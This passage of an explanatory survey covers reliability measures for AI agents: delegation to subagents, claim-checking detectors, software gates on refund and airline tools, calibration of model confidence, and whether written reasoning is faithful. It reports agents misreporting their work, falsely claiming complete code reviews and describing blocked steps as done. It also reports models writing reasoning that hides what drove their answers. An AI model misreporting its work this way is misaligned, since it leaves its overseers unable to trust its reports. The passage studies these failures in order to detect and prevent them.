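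Dividing up the work had a clearer effect. Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six of their models. Half of the prompts required the agent to hand substantial parts of the job to subagents (additional agents that report back to it), and half prohibited this. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files opened from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%.

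With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. Misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183 because far fewer reviews were incomplete, even though a larger share of the incomplete ones was misleading (93.8%, compared with 80.7%). A shop auditing 200 old refunds could similarly split them among several agents, but it would still need to check the logs for any refunds they missed.

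Smyth and colleagues varied only the delegation instruction. They did not compare agents with and without an explicit checklist, or test Anthropic's instruction to audit each claim against a tool result. Without that instruction, Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

Yang and colleagues came closer to testing a checklist, but they gave it to a reviewing model rather than to the agent doing the work. Their detector, built with GPT-6 Astra, checks an agent's report and log for misreported results, evidence about the wrong thing, overstated completion and faulty technical explanations. They compared it with the same model given the same material and one general question, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

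| | General question | Detector with named checks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found | 59.7% | 87.0% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 78.8% | 90.9% |

The detector found many more of the problems than the other method did and raised a smaller share of false alarms. Yang and colleagues caution that the two methods differed in other ways, so the named checks may not explain the whole difference. Their labels also served as the answer key and may share some of the detector's errors.

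A shop could use the same approach by giving a second model the refund agent's report and log, along with three questions. Does the log contain a query for this order number? Does the purchase date in the report match the one the query returned? Does the inspection note support the report's description of the headphones' condition? Software can answer the first two without a model, so the second model needs to judge only the third.

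## Gates enforced by a program outside the model

Reading the log after an agent has finished can reveal a skipped lookup, but by then the shop may have paid the refund. Software can check the log earlier, when the agent tries to approve the refund, and block the approval if the lookup is missing.

A prompt can't guarantee that a model will do the lookup. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) contrasts an instruction in a prompt with an "if" statement in a program. A model samples each decision, so it may not follow the instruction, while a program takes the branch exactly when the condition holds. Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern*, a guide for developers of customer-service agents, applies this to identity checks by having code, rather than a model, send unverified customers straight to the check.

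### Locking the refund function

The agent can only ask the shop's software to run the refund function, so the shop can put the lock inside that function:

```
approve_refund(order_number):
    record = the record fetched for order_number in this session
    if there is no record:
        return "Not approved. Fetch this order's record first."
    if days since record.purchase_date > 30:
        return "Not approved. The purchase is over 30 days old."
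    if record shows an earlier refund:
        return "Not approved. The shop has already refunded this order."
    pay the refund
```

If the agent tries to approve the headphones refund before looking up the order, it gets the first message and the shop pays nothing. If it then fetches the record and tries again, it gets the second message, because the purchase was 34 days ago. The missing-record condition checks only that the agent looked up the order. The next two conditions apply the policy to the record, so a refund outside the limit can't go through even if the agent misreads the date.

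### Locks on an airline agent's tools

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates like these on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The agent had the airline's policy in writing, but its tools would carry out any well-formed request, including a cancellation that the policy forbade. In 78% of its failures, GPT-4o mini left the database in a wrong state without triggering an error message.

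The researchers added four rules that checked the database before each change. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and from 30.8% to 43.1% when they repeated the test with 750 runs. The chance of getting a task right five times in a row rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test.

In one task, the customer gives false information to support a cancellation. Agents with the lock handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without it in at most 1 of 16. The lock worked because it used the booking record instead of what the customer said, just as the shop's lock would not rely on "about a month ago".

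Blocking a wrong action doesn't ensure the agent finds the right one. In another task, the agent kept running into the same block and failed all five attempts. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the rules and tested them on the same tasks. They did not try stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt.

A gate works best when it is attached to the function that makes the change. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents in bank customer service. Software tracked the phase of each conversation and required an identity check before the action phase, but when it misjudged the phase, an agent could change an account without the check. After the researchers attached the same check to the tools that change accounts, they found no unauthorised changes in 467 cases, and agents completed about as many tasks as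 before.

### StateGate's loop

A long job may need checks at several stages. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *StateGate*, describe a program that takes an agent through them in order:

1. The program gives the agent a short general introduction, the instructions for the current stage, and only the tools for that stage.
2. The agent does the work, saves its results as files, and records what it claims to have done.
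3. A validator, which is ordinary software, looks for the required evidence in the saved files instead of trusting the claim.
4. If anything is missing, the program adds a list of the missing items to the prompt and runs the stage again, up to a set number of retries.
5. If the stage passes, the program records this where the agent can't edit it and starts the next stage. If the retries run out, the program stops and reports a failure.

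In the shop's version, the agent would start with only the order lookup. It would get the approval function in the last stage, after the validator finds a saved record with the right order number and a purchase date.

An instruction can move from the prompt to the validator only if it has an objective test, leaves evidence in a file, applies at the boundary between stages, and contains nothing else the agent needs to know. An instruction to look up the purchase date can move, but one to judge whether scratched headphones are resalable stays in the prompt. StateGate also tampers with sample files to confirm that each check fails when it should.

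Huang and colleagues support the design with a short calculation. When the instructions are only in the prompt, a model's chance of following them all falls as the list grows, as it did in Eliav's essay tests. With a validator that errs with probability δ at each of m checks, they calculate this chance as (1 − δ)ᵐ, which is 1 for a perfect validator. The calculation leaves out stages that the agent cannot complete. A perfect validator prevents any run from continuing past an unfinished stage, so some runs may never reach the end.

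They compared four methods on a security audit, in which the agent had to find one hidden flaw in a login system. It first had to convert program files into readable code and then analyse them:

| Method | Files converted | Files analysed | Time | Flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long prompt | 6 | 6 | 34.7 min | No |
| Stages without gates | 0 | 0 | 55.1 min | No |
| Stages with gates, but the agent reports its own progress within each | 25,232 | 19 | 79.8 min | No |
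| StateGate | 178 | 178 | 66.5 min | Yes |

The third method produced a very large number of files and analysed fewer than one in a thousand of them. A gate that counts converted files can't detect whether the agent has read any of them.

This is very weak evidence that StateGate works better. The paper reports a single result for each method, on one task with one flaw. If each of the four methods had a 50% chance of finding the flaw, StateGate would be the only one to find it one time in sixteen. The researchers also chose a flaw that an agent could find only by completing every stage, which favours a method that enforces stages.

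### Showing, advising and enforcing

In a much larger experiment, reported in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) directly compared advice with enforcement. Models managed purchasing projects in which a user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and sometimes mentioned steps that were already complete. To succeed, a model had to carry out every permitted step once, repeat a step only when the user ordered it, and do nothing else.

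The researchers varied how the agent learned which steps were complete, blocked or cancelled. It had either the conversation alone, an accurate checklist as well, a direct instruction at each turn (such as "already done"), or that instruction plus software that refused forbidden steps. The table gives success rates over 128 ten-step projects per result:

| | Qwen3-235B, no thinking | Qwen3-235B, thinking | Qwen3.6-35B, no thinking |
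|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction at each turn | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Instruction and enforcement | 98% | 95% | 98% |

In one case, Qwen3-235B noted that the checklist marked a step as done and then carried it out again.

The scores in the bottom row reflect the software more than the models, since a simple program that attempted every requested step, whatever its status, would score about 99% behind the same gate. With thinking on, the difference between advice and enforcement could be due to chance, so a current reasoning model may gain little from enforcement on tasks like these. Even with thinking off, Qwen3-235B's gain from enforcement over advice was no longer statistically significant under a more lenient scoring method, which did not penalise an agent for quoting a step's code while refusing to do the step.

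An agent that kept its own written record did better than one that received the accurate checklist (70% versus 55% for Qwen3-235B without thinking), even though nobody verified the record. This gives some support for having a model fill in the findings itself, as the shop's form does.

On τ²-bench's airline tasks, enforcement raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%, but showing the model the record without enforcement raised it to 52%. Qwen3.6-35B gained nothing from enforcement because it rarely attempted a forbidden change. The main advantage of enforcement is that it blocks every forbidden change, provided the program's rule and records are right.

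### When a lock stops the right action

A program enforces an incorrect rule just as consistently. Suppose the shop extends its limit to 60 days for Christmas presents but forgets to update `approve_refund`. The software would then refuse every valid refund between day 31 and day 60, even if the agent applied the new policy correctly.

Reddy and colleagues checked each block against the correct solution to the task. These are the results for the four rules in their main test:

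| Rule | Right blocks | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only if the fare, timing and insurance rules allow it | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 70 | 20 |
| Follow the baggage allowance | 2 | 40 |
| Do not change the number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

The baggage rule was wrong 95% of the time. The rule that requires reading a record first is the closest to the shop's lookup requirement. Its 20 wrong blocks may overstate the harm, because they count as wrong if the correct solution includes the same change, even though the agent could still have made that change after reading the record. Even so, when the researchers removed the rules one at a time, success fell only without the cancellation rule. Locks that apply the policy itself may therefore help more than locks that only require a lookup.

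Wrong blocks were also the main remaining problem in the purchasing projects. Across ten sets of tests with Qwen3-235B, Zhang and colleagues found 68 permitted steps that the agent failed to complete with the gate in place. The software had wrongly marked 35 of them as blocked. When the researchers added errors to the software's records, success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of about 0.8 errors per project, and to 41% with about 1.9.

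A gate can also fail by matching a user's request to the wrong step in the project. The software used a model for this matching. When the researchers reworded the requests, the model still matched almost 98% of them correctly, but the success rate with enforcement fell from 100% to 78% because one wrong match could make a whole project fail.

Enforcement did the most harm on PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent recognises the right moment to do something it planned earlier. Qwen3.6-35B scored 63% with the conversation alone, 72% with a checklist, and 55% when software determined the right moment and enforced it. The software blocked about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were right.

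Blocking a step can also lead the agent to report falsely that it was done. In one set of tests, the software sent the agent notice of a refusal only on the next turn, and 70 of 86 replies about refused steps read as if the work was complete. When the notice came in the same turn, none of the 89 replies did. The shop's function should therefore return its refusal before the agent writes to the customer. An employee should also be able to review blocked refunds, since the agent can't correct a faulty rule.

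### The same rule as text and as a gate

A written rule can affect different agents in different ways. In Dhuri's experiments on small web applications, the one-page rules file lowered Codex CLI's score on the hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI had applied the rule about unique keys more broadly than the others. A program would have applied the same interpretation to all four agents, though that interpretation could also have been wrong.

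In a separate set of tasks, Dhuri put a filter between three of the agents and a practice service to block any request on a fixed list. The agents made such requests in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it, and the filter blocked them all. When there was no filter and the agents had only a neutral file, such requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

These figures can't show whether the filter worked better than the written rules, because a scripting error kept Dhuri from running the rules file without the filter. The difference between two and three runs is also too small to show whether the file had any effect.

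Dhuri cites a more direct comparison from another project, ContextCov, which turned written rules for coding agents into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. Written instructions can still have a large effect. Dhuri also cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which coding agents had instruction files that no longer matched the code. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

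### Checking only selected actions

Checking every action can be expensive when the checker is a model. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, trained a small model to score each action that a coding agent proposes. If the score is high enough, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it proposes alternatives, and the small model picks the best one. They tested this with the agent model MiniMax-M2.7 on 500 programming tasks:

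| When actions are checked | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| At selected steps (3.4% of them) | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| At every step, by a small model | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| At every step, by the agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| After three complete attempts, by choosing one | 75.9% | 3.50 |

Selective checking cost 52% to 67% less than comparing alternatives at every step. These figures leave out the cost of running the small model, so the real saving would be somewhat smaller. Selective checking succeeded on about nine more tasks in 500 than no checking, but results varied by around a percentage point between repeated runs, so the gain may be partly chance. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, the success rate rose by a similar amount, from 72.6% to 74.3%, at 1.13 times the cost.

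In a preliminary test, the model solved 76.6% of tasks when only the steps at the end of a job were checked and 75.0% when every fifth step was checked, though each figure comes from a single run. The obvious place for the shop's most careful check is the approval, because a wrong refund loses money while an unnecessary lookup does little harm. The shop's date check is ordinary code, so it is practical to run on every approval.

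### What software can confirm

Software checks form much more reliably than meaning. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of check on requests to tools. Fixed rules caught every error of form, such as text where the tool needed a number. A helper model checked for errors of meaning and caught only 63% to 71% of them, depending on the model. An example of such an error would be entering "Apple Inc." in a share-price tool that needs the symbol "AAPL".

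The shop's lock has a similar weakness. If the agent fetches the customer's previous order by mistake and then approves a refund on that order, the two numbers match and the lock opens. The shop could prevent this by taking the order number from the return label instead of from the agent.

Passing a gate also shows only that none of the listed reasons for refusal applies, as *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (2026) points out about a similar system. Like the shop's form, `approve_refund` can't apply a final-sale rule that nobody has added to it. A passed test likewise rules out only the problems it checks for.

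It is even harder to confirm that an agent weighed its evidence well, for example when it decides whether the scratched headphones can be resold. Huang and colleagues accept this limit in StateGate, which can make an agent open the code and write a report but can't ensure that the report's conclusion is correct.

The shop could avoid part of the problem by having the returns desk mark each item "resalable" or "not resalable" during the inspection. The lock could then read that field, and the employee inspecting the headphones would decide whether the scratches made them unfit for resale.

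## What added reasoning does to confidence

Even with locks in place, some refund decisions will depend on the model's judgement. The shop could ask the model how confident it is in each recommendation and have an employee review any below, say, 90%. That works only if the stated confidence is a fair guide to the model's accuracy, and a gate that adds reasoning can change both the confidence and the accuracy.

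### Calibration, the gap and the calibration error

A model is perfectly calibrated if, whenever it states a confidence of p, it is right a share p of the time:

P(answer is correct | stated confidence = p) = p

As a formula, the overconfidence gap is:

gap = average stated confidence − share of answers that are correct

Suppose that without a gate, the model gets 60 of 100 refund requests right and states 80% confidence every time. With a gate, it gets 65 right and states 95% confidence every time. The gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 20 points to 30. The shop has an employee review every recommendation below 90% confidence, so without the gate the employee would review all 100, including the 40 wrong ones. With the gate, the employee would review none, and 35 wrong recommendations would go through.

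The gap can also hide errors that cancel out. If the model states 95% on half the requests and 65% on the other half, and gets 80% of each half right, its average confidence matches its accuracy and the gap is zero. Yet both figures are 15 points off. Expected calibration error (ECE) counts such errors. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the size of the gap in each bin, and averages them, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

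ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. In this example the ECE is 15 points. Overconfidence in one bin can offset underconfidence in another when we calculate the gap, but not when we calculate the ECE, so the ECE is never smaller than the gap.

Confidence figures can have a low ECE and still not be useful. A model that states 80% confidence on every request and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but the shop cannot use its figures to decide which requests to review. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

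### Three measures of confidence

Studies of reasoning and confidence don't all measure the same thing. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, compare three kinds of measure, which the shop could apply to the headphones request like this:

- **Stated confidence.** The model writes that it is 95% sure.
- **Answer-token probability.** Software reads the probability that the model assigned to the word "Refuse" as it wrote it.
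- **Agreement.** The shop runs the same request ten times. If eight runs recommend refusal, the confidence is 80%.

Measuring agreement between answers works with any model but requires ten runs. Using token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, but the companies behind the leading reasoning models generally don't provide them.

The meaning of a confidence figure also depends on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a figure given before reasoning estimates whether the model can solve the question, while one given afterwards estimates whether its answer is right. A refund gate needs the later estimate, so the confidence field belongs after the recommendation.

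### Reasoning models compared with models that answer directly

The best evidence that reasoning improves calibration comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). It compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same or closely related models on six sets of 1,000 questions. Each model answered, then rated its confidence on a ten-level scale from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

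Better accuracy doesn't explain all of this. On the trivia set TriviaQA, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen got 72.7% right and its non-reasoning counterpart 71.8%, but their ECEs were 4.2 and 12.9 points, respectively. The non-reasoning model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence classes.

The count of 33 needs two qualifications, though neither changes the overall pattern. The published tables give identical figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, on all six datasets. This looks like a copying error, so there may be only 30 separate results. In one of the 33 comparisons, on mathematics, the reasoning model's ECE was slightly worse, at 10.5 points against 9.4.

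To see when the improvement came, Yoon and colleagues cut off the reasoning at eleven equally spaced points, from before the first word to the end, and asked for an answer and a confidence class each time. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved as they reasoned further. The non-reasoning models also wrote out steps, but their calibration did not improve and sometimes got worse.

They then had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, and asked the model to answer again from the edited text:

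| ECE in points | TriviaQA | Harder trivia set |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 4.2 | 19.5 |
| Without the passage assessing its own confidence | 6.3 | 18.7 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 10.9 | 26.2 |
| Without exploration and backtracking | 16.1 | 34.1 |
| No reasoning | 15.0 | 35.9 |

Removing exploration and backtracking, which left only the steps that supported the final answer, hardly changed accuracy but almost eliminated the calibration benefit. A gate could have the same effect if its form asks only for findings that support the recommendation. The passage in which the model assessed its own confidence made little difference, so a line such as "think carefully about how confident you are" may not add much.

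The effect of the hedging phrases is less reassuring, because it suggests that the model's confidence depends partly on how its own text sounds. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that suppressing certain phrases in the reasoning changed models' stated confidence.

The way a prompt asks for confidence also greatly affects calibration. R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 4.2 points to 18.4 when it wrote its confidence as a number instead of choosing a class. On the harder trivia set, three of the four reasoning models tested this way had no better ECE than their non-reasoning counterparts. The shop's gate should therefore offer a short list of confidence levels rather than ask for a percentage.

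### More reasoning by the same model

A model that reasons may be better calibrated than one that doesn't, but more reasoning doesn't necessarily improve calibration further. When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to the end of the models' reasoning to make them continue, calibration did not reliably improve.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They asked four reasoning models to answer five sets of questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The models often stated confidence above 85%, even when they were wrong. Two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, then answered at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

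The paper's abstract reports that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but the results are more mixed. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On the doctoral-level science questions of GPQA, raising effort from low to high increased accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. Calibration worsened on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which every model scored below 40%. Accuracy there rose only a little and the ECE rose by more, which makes sense because a model that doesn't know a fact can't work it out by thinking for longer.

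Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Since none of these answers were right, the ECE equals the model's average confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. This comparison leaves out the right answers, where higher confidence would have been justified.

The team compared a plain request for an answer and a confidence with three other prompts, which asked the model to analyse the question step by step, to give a confidence for every step, or to list five guesses. On average, all four prompts produced about the same accuracy and calibration. A general instruction to reason therefore seems to do little for a reasoning model's calibration or accuracy.

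Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reach a stronger conclusion, but they measured something different. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) label many findings with the experts' confidence, such as "medium confidence". The researchers hid the labels on 300 findings and asked models to guess them. They did the same with official ratings of how likely various substances are to cause cancer. In this experiment, a model counted as overconfident if it guessed a higher label than the experts gave, whether or not it was too sure of its own guess.

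Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested with different amounts of reasoning. On the climate findings, its average guess was 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens of reasoning. On the cancer ratings, its average guess was 15.6% too high without reasoning and 35.6% too high with 320 tokens. These are small amounts of reasoning for a model that could use up to 24,576 tokens. Accuracy on the climate findings was 41.7% without reasoning, peaked at 45.0%, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. With 300 findings, some of this variation is probably chance.

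Searching the web helped far more than reasoning did, raising the accuracy of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on the climate findings from 48.7% to 89.3%. But the IPCC's public reports print each label right after the finding, so the model may have found the answers there. If so, the search was much like opening the order record, which also contains the answer in the shop example.

### Figures that cannot both be right

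Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose one way reasoning might cause overconfidence. If a model starts with a wrong guess, its later text tends to support that guess, and the accumulating support raises the model's confidence without making the guess more likely to be right.

Their evidence for this is weak. They used 47 trick questions, and only 574 of 1,368 replies were usable. They tested just one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with more than one amount of reasoning:

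| Reasoning | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 49.3 points | 4.4 points |
| Light | 73.2% | 24.9 points | 10.4 points |
| Medium | 65.3% | 33.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 24.5 points | 1.5 points |

The last two columns contradict each other in every row, because the ECE cannot be smaller than the gap. With heavy reasoning, for example, the gap is 24.5 points, so the ECE must be at least 24.5 points, but the reported value is 1.5. Averaging the figures over three runs can't explain this. Either at least one column is wrong or the two columns cover different replies.

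Whichever column is right, the model was better calibrated with heavy reasoning than with none. The reported ECE also falls steadily from light to heavy reasoning. The table therefore gives little support to the idea that long reasoning causes overconfidence.

### Why the measures move apart

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure confidence. Welch and colleagues tested models that answer questions about images, with and without reasoning. They had 16 pairs of results, from four models on four datasets, and calculated the ECE for all three measures:

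| Measure | Better calibrated with reasoning | Worse calibrated with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Self-report | 10 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Agreement across ten runs | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

(For the self-report, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "yes" rather than "no".)

Token probabilities become a worse guide to whether an answer is right, because the reasoning usually reveals the answer before the model gives it. Once the refund model has written "34 days is over the limit, so I should refuse", the probability that its recommendation begins with "Refuse" is close to 100%, even if the model copied the wrong purchase date. That probability shows that the recommendation follows from the reasoning, but it is very weak evidence that the reasoning is right.

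To test this explanation, the researchers masked every mention of the final answer in reasoning that contained it, then recalculated the answer's probability. They scored how well the probabilities identified wrong answers, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect. On questions that need outside knowledge, the score was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Masking the answer raised it to 0.48, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The result was less clear on visual mathematics, where masking random tokens did a lot of damage, perhaps because it disrupted the calculation.

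The length of the reasoning doesn't explain the inflated probabilities, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence. However, *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined a method that discards reasoning with low token probabilities and found that much of what it detected was length. Shorter reasoning tends to be right more often.

Agreement between runs avoids the problem because each run starts its reasoning from scratch and can reach a different answer. But if all ten runs use the same wrong order record, they will probably all produce the same wrong recommendation.

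Stated confidence can have a similar weakness to token probability. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered questions, stated their confidence, and then chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, even in reasoning models. However, in four of seven tests with reasoning models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than a measure derived from token probabilities did.

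### Reconciling the studies

The five main studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Task | Models | Comparison | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Trivia, mathematics, exam questions | Six open models of about 32 billion parameters | Reasoning model against non-reasoning counterpart | Stated class |
| Mei and colleagues | Science, general knowledge, short facts | Four commercial or large open models | Low, medium and high effort | Stated number |
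| Lacombe and colleagues | Guessing experts' labels | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning budgets from zero upwards | Average label guessed |
| Welch and colleagues | Questions about images | Four small or medium open models | With and without reasoning | Token probability, self-report, agreement |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Trick questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Four prompts asking for more or less reasoning | Stated number |

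The first two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. One found that some reasoning is better than none, and the other found that extra reasoning helps on some questions and hurts on others.

The effect also seems to depend on the task, since stated confidence tends to become more accurate where reasoning improves the answers. In the image study, stated confidence became more accurate in all eight comparisons on visual mathematics and expert exam questions, where reasoning mostly raised accuracy. It became less accurate in all four comparisons on questions that need outside knowledge, where reasoning lowered every model's accuracy. The difference between GPQA and SimpleQA also fits this pattern. But in the trivia results from Yoon and colleagues, calibration improved with little change in accuracy, so better answers can't be the whole explanation.

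For the shop, reasoning is therefore more likely to justify higher confidence in a refund amount than in a judgement about scratches. None of these studies used refund decisions or any current leading model, so the shop would need to compare stated confidence with actual outcomes on its own cases.

### Asking for reasons for doubt

A gate could require the model to argue against its own recommendation before it states its confidence. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested something very close to this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 hard programming tasks. One agent wrote a patch (a change to the code), and a second agent using the same model estimated the chance that it worked. In the ordinary version, the second agent reviewed the patch. In the other, its prompt told it to look for bugs and report them before estimating.

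| | Patches that worked | Average estimate, ordinary review | Fall in estimate after bug hunt, failed patches | Fall in estimate after bug hunt, working patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 12 points | 11 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 18 points | 5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 16 points | 8 points |

Looking for bugs lowered the ECE from 42 to 30 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of success, but the patch failed. The bug hunter had given it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new field.

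To be useful, doubt should lower confidence more when the answer is wrong. That happened with Gemini and Claude, although neither difference was statistically significant. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount whether or not the patch worked, so the prompt lowered its confidence without making it better at identifying failures. For GPT, a statistical correction to the ordinary estimates reduced the ECE to 1 point, much lower than with the bug hunt. The shop could do something similar with its own records. If recommendations marked "almost certain" are right 80% of the time, it can treat that label as 80%. The bug hunt also cost more than twice as much as the ordinary review, at $0.52 per patch against $0.23.

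Even after the bug hunt, agents gave 45% of failed patches at least a 70% chance of working, compared with 72% of failed patches after the ordinary review.

Mei and colleagues tried a related prompt on general questions, giving the model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asking how likely the answer was to be right. A neutral request slightly worsened calibration on average. Asking the copy to identify flaws in the reasoning before rating the answer improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA. It worsened calibration for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly doubling the share of answers with a confidence of 90% to 95%. Because the effect varies by model, it is worth testing such a prompt on the model a shop uses.

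Considering the other side can also slow the growth of confidence during an argument. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models' confidence in winning usually rose 10 to 11 points over a debate. When the prompt told them to consider why their opponent could win, it rose only about 3 points, from 67% to 70%. The final figure is still too high, since only one side can win and the average should be 50%.

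Agreement between two models can also inflate confidence. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models debated questions about cause and effect. The debates corrected 577 wrong answers the first model gave with more than 90% confidence, but they also sharply raised confidence in whatever answer the two models settled on. If the shop uses a second model to check recommendations, the pair's confidence after a discussion would not be independent confirmation.

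Presenting a model's answer as someone else's may help it catch errors. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were also less overconfident when the prompt presented their answer as the user's input.

### Whether displayed steps mislead readers

A gate's written steps may also affect the confidence of the employee who reads them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people eight difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants had finished high school and knew some science, but most could not solve such problems themselves. They earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. There were five versions, with 25 people in each:

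| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

(The last column follows from the accuracy rates in the paper.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning is "persuasive but not informative", but their figures only weakly support this. The full reasoning made people accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.4%, the same as with arguments for and against. The one-sided argument looks more harmful, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so a difference of five or six points could easily be due to chance.

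If wrong approvals are what cost the shop money, the arguments for and against look like the best choice, since people who read them accepted the fewest wrong answers. Unlike the people in this experiment, refund staff can also open the order record and check whether "34 days" is true.

Staff may be less likely to use what they know after reading the model's reasons, an effect that *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports in its title. For the study's longer version of the reasoning, the researchers had a model condense Gemini 2.5 Pro's text into three reasons supporting the final decision. Participants therefore read something closer to a one-sided argument than to raw reasoning with its doubts and dead ends.

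An employee holding the headphones can see scratches that the inspection note describes badly or leaves out. If employees at the returns desk mark whether items can be resold, they should do so before the screen shows the model's recommendation and reasons.

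## Testing whether the written reasoning drives the answer

A model's written reasons may be sound and still have had little to do with how it reached its recommendation. Researchers can test for this without access to the model's internal workings by changing something the model reads, or something it has written, and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Faithful, correct and plausible reasoning

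Faithful reasoning is not necessarily correct or plausible. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer, correct if its steps are true and the answer is right, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing.

If a colleague has added "I'd refuse this one" to the headphones request and the model refuses for that reason alone, but writes that 34 days is over the limit, its reasoning is correct and plausible but unfaithful. If the model instead miscounts, writes "24 days" and approves the refund because of that number, its reasoning is faithful but wrong. Grading only the recommendation would catch the error in the second case but miss the unfaithful reasoning in the first.

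Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Korbak and colleagues compare a chain of thought to the activity in a single layer of the model, since both capture only part of how the model reached its answer. Because a partial account can still be useful, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker standard, monitorability, which requires only that the text help a reader predict what the model will do.

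### Planting a hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tried to push models towards wrong answers. In one version, they arranged the worked examples so that the right option was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Across 13 reasoning tasks, this lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 points. The models wrote arguments for the wrong answers that almost never mentioned the pattern in the examples or the user's suggestion.

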